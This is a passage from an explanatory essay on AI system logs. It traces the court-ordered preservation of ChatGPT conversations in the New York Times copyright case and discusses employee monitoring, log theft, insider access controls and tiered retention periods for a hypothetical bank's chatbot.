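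MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. The concern is reasonable, because someone who gets ChatGPT to reproduce a paywalled article might well delete the chat afterwards, and the surviving chats could then understate the problem. But the order to preserve chats also covered people who had asked about their health or their marriage and had no part in the case. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, a law firm's account, reports that the judge thought it too early to decide whether the order was proportionate. She gave the same reason a few days later when she refused OpenAI's request to reconsider.

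OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the order an "overreach". The Decoder reported that security experts advised people not to share sensitive data with ChatGPT, and that some companies thought OpenAI might be breaching its contracts with them. Willison expected OpenAI's business to suffer, because paying API customers could move to providers that no court had stopped from deleting data as promised.

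The two sides negotiated the end of the order. In August the judge approved their plan to sample the preserved chats. On 9 October she approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's duty to keep new chats. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts.

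In November 2025, OpenAI was resisting an order to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), the law lecturer Ryan Kriger criticized the company's privacy argument, saying, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

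In July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade its users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). The sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence, and OpenAI was still opposing them in mid-August, as Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

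Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times’ AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI had also asked for the logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool that the Times uses, and that the judge refused in September 2025 because they were neither relevant nor proportional to the needs of the case. So courts don't automatically order parties to hand over AI logs, but a company can't predict which of its logs will matter in a future dispute.

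Under a similar order, the mortgage bank would have to stop destroying its customers' keys. It should therefore be able to suspend destruction for only one country, product or period. OpenAI could exclude European conversations only if it could identify them, which would be very difficult without a region field in the log. Data that a company never stored is safest, since an order to preserve logs can't bring it back.

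### Employees, thieves and the people who read logs

Logs also record the people who work with the system. A manager could use entries like the one showing that HR reviewer 14 spent 40 seconds on the analyst's file to rank every reviewer by speed. Transcripts of coding sessions contain everything the engineer typed, including questions they might be embarrassed to ask a colleague. The AEPD warns that a company could combine the logs of different components into detailed profiles of its employees' behaviour. But it also considers checking on employees to prevent abuse and bias a legitimate purpose of tracing data.

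The AEPD recommends recording only what traceability and security require, replacing names with codes, and setting expiry dates. Someone outside the reviewers' line of management could keep the list that matches codes to names, and open it only for a complaint. But codes offer little anonymity in a team of three. A binding rule against using the log for pay or performance reviews would probably protect staff better. It would also help keep the log complete, because employees who feel watched may switch to AI tools that the company doesn't record.

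Logs attract thieves because they bring together information that a company otherwise keeps in separate systems. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists files, credentials and payment information among the things people entrust to ChatGPT. At 10,000 agent runs a day, six months of events come to 220 GB, which a thief could copy in about half an hour over a one-gigabit connection. Separate stores and encryption help only if the keys aren't on the same server as the logs.

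Some of the people who misuse a log will have permission to open it. AESIA recommends recording who accessed each record, with what level of permission, from where and when. The bank should also record the reason, such as a complaint number. A program could then flag any access that matches no open complaint, such as an employee reading about a neighbour's divorce out of curiosity. Someone other than the log's administrators should receive these alerts. If staff work from copies of the log, the bank has to record who reads those too.

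### How long to keep them

Harm can surface years after the log entry that would explain it. A customer with a five-year fixed rate may discover that her mortgage is unaffordable only when the rate changes. A company that has deleted its logs by then can't help her or defend itself. EU law accepts long retention for some purposes. PPC Land cites the rules against money laundering, which require firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends.

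The argument for short retention is that it protects people whose records nobody will ever need. Each extra year exposes all of them to thieves, curious staff and other people's lawsuits, to help the few who complain late. Kriger's objection to OpenAI applies here too, since a company that cites privacy when a court asks for logs should have kept fewer of them.

The company can resolve much of this disagreement by dividing the log into parts, each with its own retention period. The periods below are suggestions for the mortgage bank, and financial rules may require longer ones.

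| Part of the record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions, templates, tests and approvals | The life of the product plus ten years | They contain almost no customer data |
| Recommendations and rule checks, under a code | Five years | Reviewers can look for patterns across customers |
| Full conversations, encrypted for each person | One year | Most complaints should arrive by then |
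| Conversations linked to a complaint or incident | Until the dispute ends | They are evidence |

The bank should base the one-year figure on its own complaint records. Even that figure will be too short, because the records leave out people who haven't yet noticed the harm.

Under this plan, a customer who discovers the problem in year five would learn which template was live and what BankGPT recommended, but not what she had told it. Her one remedy under the GDPR is the right to ask the bank to keep data that she needs for a legal claim and that it would otherwise delete. That helps only if she suspects something within the first year.

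The bank could also send her a copy of the conversation and its salt on the day it takes place, keep the salted hash in its chain, and delete its own copy after a year. Five years later she could produce the text and salt, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the text was genuine. Some customers would lose their copies, though. The payroll analyst would gain nothing unless her employer had also sent her the profile that the software scored.
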